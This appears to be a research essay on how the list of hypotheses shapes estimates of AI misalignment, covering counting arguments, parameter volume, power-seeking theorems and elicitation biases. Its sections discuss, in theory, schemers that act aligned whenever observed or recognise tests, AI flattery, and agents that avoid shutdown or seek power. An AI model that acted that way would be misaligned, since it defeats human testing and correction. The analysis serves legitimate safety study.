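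Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, measured the bias toward simple functions in networks with seven yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible inputs and about 3 × 10^38 possible functions. They drew 100 million random parameter settings and estimated each function's complexity from how far a compression algorithm could shorten its list of outputs. With each extra bit of complexity, the probability of a function roughly halved, while the number of functions roughly doubled. These effects nearly canceled, so a random network was about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one, although almost all functions are complex.

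They then drew the parameters from a distribution eight times as wide. The simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but complex functions were so numerous that random networks usually computed one of them. Networks that started from parameters drawn this way also generalized worse after training when the task was simple. Only the distribution had changed, not the architecture or the set of possible functions. In another common type of network, widening the distribution made little difference.

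Measuring volume by counting parameter settings also changes how much the variety of schemer goals matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network has 100 parameters that can each be 0 or 1. An AI that wants gold coins needs 40 parameters set to particular values, so 2^60 settings produce one. A schemer needs the same 40, another 10 to work out how good performance serves its goal, and 10 more to store the goal. If only one goal would lead to scheming, 2^40 settings produce a schemer. If any of the 1,024 goals that fit in the last ten parameters would, those parameters can take any values, and 2^50 settings produce a schemer. The variety of goals therefore makes schemers 1,024 times as common, but coin-seekers still outnumber them by 1,024 to 1.

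Schemers could instead outnumber coin-seekers, because a schemer might be able to work out what training rewards instead of storing it. If that freed 15 parameters, 2^65 settings would produce a schemer, 32 times as many as would produce a coin-seeker. Nobody knows how many parameters either kind of AI would need.

### Why training need not follow volume

Training starts from random parameters and changes them step by step to reduce errors, so it may reach some regions of parameter space more often than their volume suggests. Mingard and colleagues compared training with drawing parameters at random until a network works. They found that the two methods reached particular functions at roughly the same rates, but other experiments found large differences.

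Chiang and colleagues proposed in 2022 that, among the network settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well take up much more volume than those that don't. If this volume hypothesis is right, a random choice among those settings would usually give a network that generalizes well. Peleg and Hein tested this in 2024 by drawing random networks until one fit the data. These networks generalized worse than trained ones, but the test used at most 32 training examples. Yang and colleagues used much more data and reported in 2026 that typical networks often did as well as trained ones or better.

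In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) looked at the sizes in between, using image-recognition networks whose parameters could take only two values. Drawing settings at random would have taken far too long, so they used a random walk through the settings that steers away from results it has already found often. The size of the correction needed to keep the walk moving shows how common each result is. The table gives their basic network's accuracy on new images, first with the typical setting that fits all the training images and then after training by gradient descent.

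| Training images | Handwritten digits, typical / trained | Clothing, typical / trained |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% / 58.7% | 31.7% / 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% / 83.2% | 62.1% / 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% / 88.5% | 67.3% / 76.4% |

The gap narrows as the data grow, which would explain why the earlier experiments disagreed. But for a deeper network on the digits, it widened from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 images. Even with 600 images, the typical setting of the basic network made more than twice as many mistakes as the trained network.

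So training can land in an atypical part of the space, at least in small networks. If an AI's accuracy can be atypical for its volume, its goals might be too, and we can't tell from these results whether those goals would be better or worse.

The training procedure also affects how well a network generalizes. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) reports experiments in which networks generalized better when each training step used a smaller batch of examples. Changing the batch size doesn't change the volume of any function, so volume alone can't explain the difference.

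Measuring volume is hard even for small networks. The longest run by Pakman and colleagues took 645 hours for a network with about 152,000 parameters. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) proposes a more efficient method, which estimates the size of the region around one network where its behavior stays nearly the same. Someone who had an aligned network and a schemer could compare their two regions, but this would not give the total volume of all schemers, because others could be elsewhere in parameter space.

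### Weighting goals by the length of their description

A description-length prior gives a weight of 2^(-K) to a goal whose description is K bits long. This is the chance that K coin flips would spell out that description. Dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights turns them into probabilities.

Suppose one aligned goal takes 10 bits to describe and a thousand unwanted goals take 30 bits each. Each unwanted goal then has about a millionth of the aligned goal's weight. Together they have about a thousandth of it, so the probability of misalignment is about 0.1%, although nearly all the goals are unwanted.

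If each unwanted goal takes only 15 bits to describe, it has 1/32 of the aligned goal's weight. Together the unwanted goals weigh about 31 times as much as the aligned goal, so the probability of misalignment is 97%. In general, if each of N unwanted goals takes d more bits to describe than the aligned goal, together they outweigh it when N is greater than 2^d.

To keep the total the same under every split, we have to weight complete descriptions of goals and give each label the combined weight of all the complete goals that fit it. If we weight labels by their own length instead, the total can change with the wording. Suppose "wants paperclips" takes 20 bits, so it weighs 2^(-20), and we split it into red and blue paperclips. If the color adds one bit, each part weighs 2^(-21), and the two add up to the original 2^(-20). But if writing "red" or "blue" adds five bits, the two parts together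 weigh only a sixteenth as much as the whole did, and the total for misalignment falls.

The total still depends on the language the descriptions are written in. The aligned goal could take 10 bits in a language with a short expression for "what the designers want" and 25 bits in a language without one. If the unwanted goals each take 30 bits in both languages, the probability of misalignment is 0.1% in the first and 97% in the second. A standard theorem limits this effect for general-purpose programming languages. Switching from one to another lengthens a description by at most the length of a program that translates between them, but that program can be much longer than the 15-bit difference in this example.

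*Solomonoff induction* (2026) objects more generally that any way of making predictions favors simplicity in some sense, because it corresponds to some way of measuring description length. The paper applies this objection to the work of Mingard and colleagues. Their result is still informative, because they used a specific compression algorithm and got similar results with other measures of complexity, but it doesn't show which AI goals are simple.

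The network itself might determine the language used to measure simplicity. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) claims that keeping a network's weights small, a common practice in training, strongly favors functions that short programs can compute. This would make the choice of language less arbitrary, but the preference is for simple functions, and an AI with a simple goal may still compute a complicated function. For example, a schemer that wants only paperclips may need a complicated program to decide when to behave well. Conversely, an AI that has learned from human text may need few extra bits to represent what its designers want, because it already has the concepts.

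### Random utility functions

A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the AI wants more. Suppose we draw each number at random between 0 and 1, and call an AI aligned if every number is within 0.1 of the one its designers would choose. Each number has at most a 20% chance of being close enough. The probability of alignment is therefore at most 0.8% with three outcomes and about one in ten million with ten.

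Once we have chosen the outcomes, we can group the utility functions however we like without changing these totals. But splitting one outcome into two and drawing a separate number for each makes alignment less likely. So the totals still depend on the list of outcomes when people use that list to choose the measure.

Researchers who study random utility functions start from an AI with random goals and ask whether it would seek power. They mostly aren't trying to estimate the probability of misalignment.

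#### Shutdown and the number of options

Turner, who later criticized counting arguments about scheming, was the lead author of an influential set of theorems on this question. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) assume a world with a finite number of states and an agent that knows which state it is in and always acts to maximize reward. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by how much reward an agent could get from a given state, averaged over many reward functions.

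Suppose an agent can choose among four states, one of which is shutdown, and will stay in the chosen one forever. If the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, it chooses the state with the highest reward. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of these, so the agent avoids it in the other 18, or 75%. The result is the same for any four different rewards.

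The theorems extend this to larger environments. Under certain conditions, if one action leaves the agent with copies of all the options another action would, plus others, the first action is best for most reward functions. In Pac-Man, for example, avoiding immediate death is best for most reward functions, because a living player can still reach many other states.

"Most" here gives equal weight to every way of assigning the same rewards to the states. Turner and colleagues point out that people may be more likely to specify some of these reward functions than others. The share also depends on how we divide the states. If we treat shutdown as three states, with a black, blue or gray screen, and the agent can care about the color, then three of the six final states are shutdown, and the agent avoids shutdown in only 50% of cases. The theorem is true in both models, but someone has to decide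 which differences between states the agent could care about.

Real AI systems don't act optimally. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the results to many kinds of imperfect agents, as long as changing some parameter, such as the reward function, can redirect them toward other outcomes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicts that trained AIs will tend to seek power for most reward functions, insofar as they optimize the reward they were trained on. The coin collector might not meet that condition, because it might have learned to want gold things in general. Engineers also choose reward functions for a purpose, so a result about most reward functions may not apply to theirs.

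#### Gallow's agent with random desires

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, gets much weaker results from a different model. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, who scores each complete way the world could be by how well it satisfies her desires. The scores are random and independent, and they all have the same expected value, with each score distributed symmetrically around it.

If Sia has to choose once between two actions, she is equally likely to prefer either one, even if one would give her more resources, because she might dislike the worlds in which she has them. With more options, the probabilities can differ. In a single choice among n actions, the probability that she prefers any given action is at least 1/2^(n-1), or 25% for three actions, provided that no two actions could lead to the same world.

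If the numbers also follow a normal distribution, Sia is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. The expected utility of an action that leads to one world for certain is a single random number. If an action could lead to many worlds, its expected utility is an average of many random numbers, which is usually closer to the middle. The action that leaves less to chance is therefore more often the best of three, and also more often the worst. In one of Gallow's examples, the probabilities that Sia chooses each of the three actions are 38%, 33% and 29%.

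This result depends on how finely we describe the worlds. Suppose an action leads to one world for certain, and we split that world into four equally likely versions. If we draw a utility independently for each version, the spread of the action's expected utility falls by half, and Sia becomes less likely to choose it from a menu of three or more. If all four versions keep the original utility, nothing changes. With only two actions, Sia is equally likely to choose either one in both cases.

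The main reason to acquire resources is to use them later, which an analysis of a single choice leaves out. When Gallow considers a series of choices, he finds that Sia tends to protect her desires from change and to prefer early actions that give her more choices later. Her preference for more choices can conflict with her preference for leaving less to chance, since more choices also make her future less predictable. In a discussion of the paper, Gallow said he didn't know which would be stronger in a particular case. He thought critics would most naturally object to his probability distribution over desires, but he wanted to know which distribution they would use instead.

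#### What holds for many distributions

Tarsney's results in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) hold for every distribution over utility functions that meets three conditions, much as Walley's bounds hold for every starting opinion. Swapping the utilities of two outcomes must never make a utility function more or less likely, no region of possible utility functions can have zero probability, and the agent must almost certainly care about something.

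In Tarsney's model, an agent's options are lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes), and a more powerful position offers a wider range of them. An agent with random goals is more than 50% likely to choose a position that offers every lottery another does plus some extra ones. If the extra lotteries extend the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose that position. Having more money might extend the range this way if money helps with any goal. Gallow's two-action result doesn't contradict this, because his agent can care about differences between the worlds that each action leads to, while in Tarsney's model the lotteries in the narrower position are also available in the wider one.

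Real choices usually involve tradeoffs, and then the answer can depend on the distribution. Suppose there are four outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any single outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. The table gives the agent's expected utility in each position.

| The agent's goals | Can rule out one outcome | Can make one outcome likelier |
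|---|---|---|
| One outcome is worth 0, the rest 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome is worth 1, the rest 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An easy-to-please agent wants to avoid its one bad outcome, while a hard-to-please agent wants a better chance of its one good outcome. Tarsney uses pairs of positions like these to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict, for every distribution he allows, which position the agent is more likely to choose.

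The prediction is more reliable if an AI could get nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome. An agent with almost any utility function would want this power, unless it had to give up a lot to get it or already expected something nearly as good. Tarsney thinks the results may be much less useful in a world where even the strongest agents have serious rivals.

#### From random goals to trained ones

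Having power is also different from trying to get it. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, distinguishes the claim that certain things would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent is likely to pursue those things. Gallow gives the example of a person who would benefit from being a billionaire but doesn't think trying to become one is worth the time and risk of failure. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that agents with several goals aren't always willing to pursue one at the expense of all the others.

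Tarsney says that he gives no argument for treating the goals of real AI systems as random. Training might produce a very different distribution from any he allows, because it rewards some outcomes and not others. Suppose that, in the example with four states, training gives a 90% probability to the 6 assignments in which shutdown has the highest reward. The agent then has only a 10% chance of avoiding shutdown, even though it avoids shutdown in 18 of the 24 assignments. Training could also shift the probabilities the other way, for example by rewarding an AI for finishing long tasks that a shutdown would interrupt.

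## When evidence rules out some of the hypotheses

A person should revise her credences when she learns something about an AI. If tests show that a model doesn't care about praise, for example, she can cross "wants praise" off her list of hypotheses. *Partition–Edit–Count* (Fox and Levav, 2004) argues that people usually handle such evidence by counting. To judge how probable an event is, they list some cases that seem equally likely, cross off the ones the evidence excludes, and report the share of the remaining cases in which the event happens.

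Crossing off the hypotheses that evidence rules out can give the wrong probabilities for the rest, even in simple problems. Suppose a university department is interviewing Ames, Boyd and Clark in random order, and has no opinion about them beforehand. After meeting Ames and Clark, it prefers Ames. The probability that Ames is the best of the three is now 2/3, because Ames is above Clark in three of the six possible rankings and comes first in two of those three. Crossing off Clark and dividing the probability equally between Ames and Boyd would give 1/2. This is too low because beating Clark is also some evidence that Ames is better than Boyd, which a person who lists only the three names can't take into account.

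### Card games and puzzles

Fox and Levav first tested their account with a card game played by 104 visitors to a student center. The experimenter shuffled an ace and four other cards, dealt two to the participant and kept three. He then looked at his cards and turned zero, one or two of them face up, but never the ace. Participants estimated the probability that he had the ace, and could trade hands with him before finding out who had it. Whoever ended up with the ace won a dollar.

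The experimenter has the ace with probability 3/5. Turning cards up doesn't change this, because he always has at least two other cards to show. But people who cross off the cards they see get 2/4 after one card and 1/3 after two. The median answers were 60% at the start, 50% after one card and 33% after two. The share of people who traded fell from 58% to 23% and then 15%, although trading always raised their chance of winning from 40% to 60%.

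In a second game, with 126 people, the experimenter either turned two cards over or only pointed at them and said they weren't the ace. When he turned them over, 66% of people answered 1/3 and 8% gave the correct 3/5. When he pointed, the figures were 48% and 26%. People apparently rule out a possibility more readily when they can see that it is false.

The next studies used well-known puzzles and varied the wording to suggest either a short list of cases or a longer one. In one puzzle, a hat contains one card that is red on both sides, one that is white on both sides, and one with a side of each color. Someone draws a card and sees a red side. The probability that the other side is also red is 2/3, because two of the three red sides that could be showing belong to the all-red card. Most people think of the two cards that could be showing red and answer 1/2. Fox and Levav suggested the longer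 list by numbering the sides.

The other puzzles were about whether a drug was the best of three, whether both of a man's children were boys, and whether a manager's colleague was as strong as she was. The participants were business students, and all except those who answered the manager puzzle were taking courses that covered probability or related subjects.

| Puzzle | Participants | Correct answers, short-list / long-list wording | Answers of 1/2, short-list / long-list wording |
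|---|---|---|---|
| Best of three drugs | 129 | 10% / 23% | 64% / 53% |
| Two boys | 122 | 3% / 31% | 85% / 39% |
| Three cards | 76 | 3% / 27% | 59% / 24% |
| Two strong managers | 68 | 9% / 43% | 64% / 20% |

The effect is clear in every puzzle except the one about drugs, where the difference in correct answers fell just short of statistical significance. Participants' written explanations for the first three puzzles also support the account. Of those who explained their answer by listing cases, 70% gave the number they would get by counting the remaining cases, and 22% gave the number they would get if they forgot to cross any off. Nobody who explained their answer with an explicit calculation got it right.

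In their last study, Fox and Levav told 71 students about two real upcoming baseball games. The Los Angeles Dodgers would play both at home against the New York Mets, who had won fewer games. One group estimated the probability that the Dodgers would win both games if they won at least one, which suggests two cases and a starting point of 1/2. The other group estimated the same probability if the Dodgers did not lose both Saturday's game and Sunday's game, which suggests three remaining cases and a starting point of 1/3. In the first group, 11% of answers were at least 25% but below 50%, compared with 35% in the second. Most answers weren't simple fractions, so people seem to have adjusted their starting point using what they knew about the teams. Fox and Levav accept that the longer wording may also have lowered answers by reminding people of ways the Dodgers could fail, rather than by changing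 how they counted cases.

The longer lists helped in these puzzles because the cases left after the evidence were still equally likely. We know this from how people shuffle cards or how children are born. A longer list of AI goals doesn't help in this way unless we know something similar about training.

### Crossing off unwanted goals

Suppose a list has one aligned item and four unwanted goals: praise, control of the reward, power and paperclips. Someone who gives each item equal probability puts misalignment at 80%. If tests rule out praise and power, two unwanted goals and one aligned item remain, so she lowers her estimate to 67%. A coherent person who started with 20% on misalignment, split into 5% for each unwanted goal, has 10% left for misalignment and 80% for alignment. Rescaling these to add up to 100% puts misalignment at 11%.

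Most people would probably be somewhere in between. Fox and Levav combine counting with other knowledge using a formula for odds that has the same form as the power model's, but counts only the remaining items. The table uses λ = 0.7 for someone whose latent credence is 20% before the tests.

| Person | Misalignment before | Misalignment after | Odds before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts the items | 80% | 67% | 4, then 2 |
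| Combines counting with her own view | 36% | 22% | 0.57, then 0.29 |
| Is coherent and started at 20% | 20% | 11% | 0.25, then 0.125 |

All three people halve their odds, so counting handles the evidence correctly here, and their answers differ only because they started with different probabilities. Counting works in this case only because the four unwanted goals were equally likely. If the coherent person had given praise and power 9% each and the other two goals 1% each, ruling out praise and power would have reduced her total to 2.4%. Someone who counts would still say 67%, because that person's method ignores how likely the ruled-out goals were.

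She can also go wrong by ignoring, as people did in the card game, how someone chose which goals to rule out. Suppose a developer knows what its AI wants and announces that it wants neither praise nor power. If the developer would have named two absent goals at random whatever the AI wanted, the announcement is no evidence of alignment. An AI with one unwanted goal still lacks the other three, so the developer can always find two to name. The coherent person should keep her probability of misalignment at 20% and raise the two remaining unwanted goals from 5% to 10% each. If independent testers had instead decided in advance to check for praise and power, and found neither, she should lower her probability of misalignment to 11%. No developer knows its AI's goals this well, but one that runs many tests and publishes only the good results creates a similar problem.

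These puzzles may not reliably show how people react to real discoveries about AI. In three experiments, Crupi, Tentori and colleagues found that people gave an event substantially different probabilities when they supposed that something was true than when they had learned that it was. Most of Fox and Levav's questions described a situation in words, although people in the card game saw the cards.

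### How the list changes the strength of evidence

Evidence rarely rules out a goal completely, but an observation is often more probable under some hypotheses than others. A hypothesis's likelihood is the probability of the observation if that hypothesis is true. An observation favors misalignment if it is more probable when the AI is misaligned than when it is aligned.

A composite hypothesis doesn't have a likelihood of its own, apart from those of its parts. Psychonomic Society's *The uncompromising red of a Ferrari* gives a simple example, in which a car is equally likely to be a Ferrari, which is always red, or a Lotus, which is red 10% of the time. The probability that the car is red is the average of 100% and 10%, or 55%. If a Ferrari were more likely than a Lotus, it would get more weight in the average. In the same way, for an observation E,

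P(E given M) = q1 × P(E given M1) + ... + qm × P(E given Mm),

where q1 is M1's share of the total probability of misalignment, and so on. A person's list can affect these shares, and through them the strength of her evidence.

Suppose an AI tells a user that a mediocre essay is excellent. In this example, which uses invented numbers, an AI that wants praise would do this 90% of the time. An AI that wants control of its reward would do it only 10% of the time, because it is careful to look honest, and so would an AI that wants power. An aligned AI would do it 30% of the time, out of misplaced kindness. If the three unwanted goals are equally likely, the probability that a misaligned AI would flatter the user is (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.37. This is higher than the 0.3 for an aligned AI, so the flattery is evidence of misalignment.

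Splitting control of the reward into three narrower goals, and power into another three, makes seven unwanted goals. If all seven get equal shares and each part has the same likelihood as the goal it came from, the average likelihood falls to (0.9 + 6 × 0.1)/7, or 0.21, and the same flattery becomes evidence of alignment. The last column of the table shows the resulting probability of misalignment for someone who starts at 20% on every list.

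| Unwanted goals, with equal shares | Likelihood of misalignment | Divided by 0.3 | Misalignment after the flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise, reward, power | 0.37 | 1.22 | 23% |
| Praise, three kinds of reward, three kinds of power | 0.21 | 0.71 | 15% |
| Three kinds of praise, reward, power | 0.58 | 1.93 | 33% |

So she can keep her starting total fixed and still reach different conclusions from different lists, because the lists can change the share she gives to praise. The flattery favors misalignment if that share is above 25% and alignment if it is below. A coherent person who splits reward and power into six parts keeps praise at a third and gives each new part a ninth, which leaves the likelihood at 0.37.

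If she gives every item on the list the same probability, including "aligned", splitting also raises the total probability of misalignment she starts with. The flattery raises that total from 75% to 79% if the list has three unwanted goals, but lowers it from 87.5% to 83% if the list has seven. The longer list still gives the higher total, even though the flattery is evidence against misalignment on that list.

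Murphy, Chen and Ross, in *Reasoning with uncertain categories*, call the use of a weighted combination "bet-hedging". A shortcut is to consider only the most likely misalignment hypothesis. Suppose a person gives power half of her credence in misalignment, praise 30% and reward 20%. The correct likelihood of the flattery under misalignment is 0.34, so the flattery slightly favors misalignment. If she considers only power, she uses 0.1 and takes the flattery as strong evidence of alignment. If someone then splits power into two equal halves, praise becomes the largest item, and she uses 0.9 instead. A split can therefore reverse her conclusion even when her credences are coherent.

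### What learning does to the bias

The pull toward equal shares should weaken as people learn how often something happens. In 2006, See, Fox and Rottenstreich published tests of this, which Fox and Levav summarize from an earlier manuscript. Participants watched colored shapes flash on a screen and later judged the probability of a particular color or shape. There were two colors and four shapes, so an equal share was 1/2 for black and 1/4 for triangles. Judgments leaned toward these equal shares even when black objects and triangles had appeared equally often. The bias was larger when participants had less opportunity to learn the frequencies.

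The sampling model of Zhu and colleagues gives a sense of how fast the bias might shrink. Suppose black objects and triangles each make up 30% of the objects a person saw, and she acts as if she had also seen one extra case for every color or shape. If she recalls two objects, her average estimate is 40% for black and 27% for triangles. If she recalls ten, the estimates are 33% and 29%, and if she recalls a hundred, they are less than a percentage point apart. The bias depends on how many cases she recalls when she answers, so someone with long experience who thinks of only a few could still be biased.

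Experience also seems to help with choices. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, found that the way options are grouped affects, for example, how people divide money among beneficiaries, and that this effect is weaker among people with more relevant experience.

In the experiment with shapes, people could see which shape had appeared. Someone watching an AI sees its behavior but has to infer its goal, so she may watch for years without getting the kind of feedback that reduced the bias.

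### When evidence can't correct the list

Even an unbiased person needs a starting probability, but enough evidence can make it unimportant. Suppose one person starts at 80% for misalignment because she counted five items, and another starts at 20%. Both then see independent test results, each twice as likely from an aligned AI as from a misaligned one, whatever the misaligned AI's goal. After four results, their probabilities are 20% and 1.5%. After ten, both are below half a percent. The first person's odds are still 16 times as high as the second's, but that hardly matters unless a mistake would be extremely harmful.

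This assumes that the list is complete, and *How Many Alternatives?* (2009) points out that in prediction and diagnosis it often isn't. If a list names four unwanted goals and has no catch-all, ruling out all four raises the probability of alignment to 100%, even if the AI has a fifth unwanted goal that nobody thought of. If someone instead starts with 80% for "aligned", 18% for the four named goals together and 2% for "some other unwanted goal", her probability of misalignment after ruling out the four is 2.4%. For someone who started with equal probabilities for the same six items, it is 50%. Neither can easily update on further evidence, because that requires knowing how likely the evidence would be under goals they haven't thought of.

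Evidence also can't correct the starting probabilities when two hypotheses predict the same observations. Suppose the two unwanted goals that remain after the tests both belong to schemers, one that wants paperclips and one that wants staples. If schemers behave exactly like an aligned AI whenever anyone is watching, the person who counted stays at 67% however many more tests the AI passes. If she had listed nine schemer goals instead of two, she would stay at 90%. The coherent person stays at 11% however the schemers are split, but she can't learn from the tests whether 11% is right.

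*Statistical learning does not always entail knowledge* (2025) studies this kind of limit mathematically, using an agent whose data reveal only certain features relevant to a claim. The agent changes its beliefs only as much as the data require, so possibilities with the same features keep their original odds relative to each other. If the data cover too few features, the agent sometimes can't fully learn whether the claim is true. For schemers, a useful new feature would have to be something other than their behavior in tests, such as how the network represents its goals.

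A small difference in behavior would be enough, though, if it had an independent chance of showing up in each test. Suppose a schemer has a 1% chance of revealing itself in each test and an aligned AI never looks like a schemer. After 100 clean tests, the person at 67% falls to 42%, and after 1,000 she is at about 0.01%. But if a schemer reveals itself only when it fails to recognize a test, it may pass all 1,000 tests of a kind it recognizes, and she should stay close to 67%.

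## Asking the question so that the list matters less

Tests may never correct a probability that came from the length of a list, so it would help to get a better number in the first place. Someone asking people how likely misalignment is can estimate how much the list changed their answers and subtract that amount, or change the question.

### Correcting answers with a model

Clemen and Ulu also designed a correction based on their mixture model, which averages a person's own view with an equal share for each option. The correction relies on a property they call interior additivity. Suppose someone's latent credences are 80% for "aligned", 10% for "wants praise", 6% for "wants power" and 4% for "wants control of its reward", and these credences get 70% of the weight in the average. She answers a separate yes-or-no question about each hypothesis, so the equal share is 50% each time.

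| Does the AI want... | Latent credence | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| praise? | 10% | 22.0% |
| praise or power? | 16% | 26.2% |
| control of its reward? | 4% | 17.8% |
| control of its reward or power? | 10% | 22.0% |
| power? | 6% | 19.2% |

Power gets 19.2% on its own, but adding it to praise raises the answer by only 4.2 points, and adding it to control of the reward raises it by the same amount. The equal share contributes 15 points to every answer, so subtracting one answer from another cancels it and leaves 70% of her 6% latent credence in power. Measured this way, the four hypotheses have increments of 56, 7, 4.2 and 2.8 points, which add up to 70. Dividing power's 4.2 points by that total recovers the 6%.

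*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* reports experiments that support the model and preliminary evidence that a simple method based on interior additivity reduces partition dependence. The method is for continuous variables, such as temperature, where an analyst can easily merge two neighboring ranges. Merging two hypotheses about an AI's goals produces a stranger question, such as "does the AI want power or control of its reward?", and people may answer it less consistently.

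An analyst can also use the mixture model to compare answers from two lists. Suppose a person gives misalignment 29% on a list of one aligned and one misaligned item, and 36.5% on a list of one aligned and three misaligned items. With P for her latent credence in misalignment and w for the weight on her own view,

0.29 = wP + (1 - w) × 0.50

0.365 = wP + (1 - w) × 0.75.

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.075 = 0.25 × (1 - w), so w is 0.7. Then wP is 0.14, and P is 20%.

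This works only if her answers are precise. The table shows what the same calculation gives when they change by a few points.

| Answer with one misaligned item | Answer with three misaligned items | w | Latent credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | 36.5% | 0.70 | 20% |
| 29% | 34.5% | 0.78 | 23% |
| 29% | 38.5% | 0.62 | 16% |
| 31% | 34.5% | 0.86 | 28% |
| 27% | 38.5% | 0.54 | 7% |
| 25% | 40% | 0.40 | -12.5% |

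The correction is therefore close to useless for one person, who may round to the nearest five or ten. It works better on averages across many people. If individual answers typically vary by 25 points and 350 people see each list, the estimate of P will typically be off by about 5 points. Replacing the two-item list with one misaligned and three aligned items cuts that to about 2 points, because the two lists' equal shares are then further apart, at 25% and 75%.

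The result also depends on the formula. Suleymanov shows how to recover latent credences from the power model, which turns answers of 29% and 36.5% into a latent credence of 21%. The sampling model, in which a person adds imaginary cases for every item, gives 26%. A third answer could show which model is right, which the first two can't. If the same person saw nine misaligned items and one aligned item, she would answer 41% under the mixture model, 45% under the power model and 52% under the sampling model.

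We can put bounds on a person's latent credence without choosing among the three. In all of them, her answer lies between her latent credence and the equal share, as long as the list tells her nothing new and the items on each side are about equally likely. If she says 29% when the equal share is 50%, her latent credence is below 29%. If she also says 17% on a list of one misaligned and nine aligned items, where the equal share is 10%, it is above 17%, and so between 17% and 29%. This method fails for people who exaggerate their own views instead of hedging, but it seems safer than giving a single corrected number.

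### Earlier answers and other anchors

Asking one person about the same event twice creates another problem, because she may remember her first answer and stay close to it. Suppose she first said 29% and would otherwise now say 36.5%. If she moves a fifth of the way back toward her first answer, she says 35%. The correction then puts w at 0.76 and her latent credence at 22%, so it underestimates the effect of the list.

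Prava and colleagues call this carryover, and their model estimates it together with partition dependence. They applied the model to two sets of probabilities that experts gave online or in a workbook. The amount of bias could depend on the order of the questions and on whether they appeared on the same page. Anchoring persisted even with careful questionnaire design, so they suggest using a model to correct the answers afterwards. According to a Grantome summary of a research project on the same two biases, few existing procedures for reducing bias suit surveys.

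Asking for a distribution instead of one number may weaken the effect of anchors. In a preregistered online experiment with 732 people, van Veldhuizen and Wengström (2024) found that an anchor affected people less when they described a full distribution than when they gave only its mean. But questioners often collect a distribution by dividing the range into intervals, and the choice of intervals can itself change the probabilities people give (partition dependence).

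An analyst could instead learn how biased an expert is from questions with known answers. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (2021), a review, lists the tendency to spread probability evenly across categories among the main biases of experts. It also describes models that use an expert's past estimates and the true values to correct new estimates. Nobody knows what goals advanced AI will have, so the past estimates would have to come from other subjects. An expert who spreads probability too evenly over stock prices may not do so over AI goals.

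### Changing the question

*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* notes that analysts have considerable discretion in how they ask for probabilities. Fox and Clemen's results support asking people who know the subject and not relying on expertise in probability alone, but neither point helps an analyst choose which list to use.

An analyst can ask for the total first and have people divide it afterwards. In the mixture model, our person says 29% for misalignment and then divides those 29 points among the unwanted goals, whether she sees three or nine. This removes the 12-point gap between the two-item list and the list with nine misaligned items, but 29% is still nine points above her latent credence. Carryover should help, because the earlier total constrains the later answers. The main drawback is that she sees the narrower goals too late for them to remind her of anything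 she had forgotten. The analyst could fix this by describing the goals before asking for the total, though the choice of examples could then affect the answer.

Asking for the probability of alignment instead of misalignment probably makes little difference. In Ding and Feldman's replication, the wording also affected people's probabilities that an event would not happen. On average, participants gave a 45% chance that the warmest day would not be a weekday when they saw the yes-or-no wording, and 33% when the wording brought all seven days to mind, a slightly larger gap than for the original question. The answers to the two questions aren't independent evidence, because participants gave the second right after the first and many probably subtracted their first answer from 100. On the stock question, though, the answers of people who saw the which-one wording averaged 18% and 76%, which add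 up to only 94%.

Another approach is to describe aligned and misaligned systems in equal detail. Misalignment's equal share is then half whether the list has one item on each side or three, so the mixture model gives 29% for both lists and the power model gives 27%. A balanced list thus protects against the effect of listing twenty unwanted goals and one good one. But it still pulls everyone's total toward 50%, and there is no reason to think 50% is a neutral figure for misalignment. In the sampling model, the length of a balanced list also matters. With five samples and one imaginary case per item, the average total rises from 29% with one item on each side to 36% with three and 40% with five.

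Experts could also write their own lists before they give any probabilities. They then couldn't take the questioner's choice of items as a hint, and they would be less likely to overlook a goal they had just written down. Their lists would still differ in length. In the mixture model, an expert with a latent credence of 20% would report 41% after listing nine unwanted goals and one aligned goal, but 20% after listing one unwanted goal and four aligned ones. Someone who works on AI risk can probably name more unwanted goals than most people, so her list might exaggerate a real difference of opinion.

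Letting people answer with a range has had mixed results. The lower and upper probabilities they give still depend on the list, unlike Walley's bounds. But in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, Smithson and Segale found that some participants widened their ranges to cover both partitions when the wording suggested a different partition from the correct one. They conclude that ranges may handle conflicting partitions better than single numbers do. The wider range can still miss the person's own view. If our person gave a range covering her answers to the lists with one and three misaligned items, she would say "29% to 36.5%", which leaves out her latent credence of 20%.

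Replacing the people with an AI model would not remove the problem either. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (2026) tested vision models that choose among listed options. In base models of every size, a merged option got less probability on average than its members had got separately.

### Combining people who use different lists

If each expert writes her own list, someone has to combine the results. In *Combining the Opinions of Experts Who Partition Events Differently*, Bordley (2009) proposes that each expert keep her own list, and that a client who wants to know about the event update her own beliefs on what the experts report. He warns that making everyone use the same list could make their probabilities less informative, because experts often think about a problem in quite different ways.

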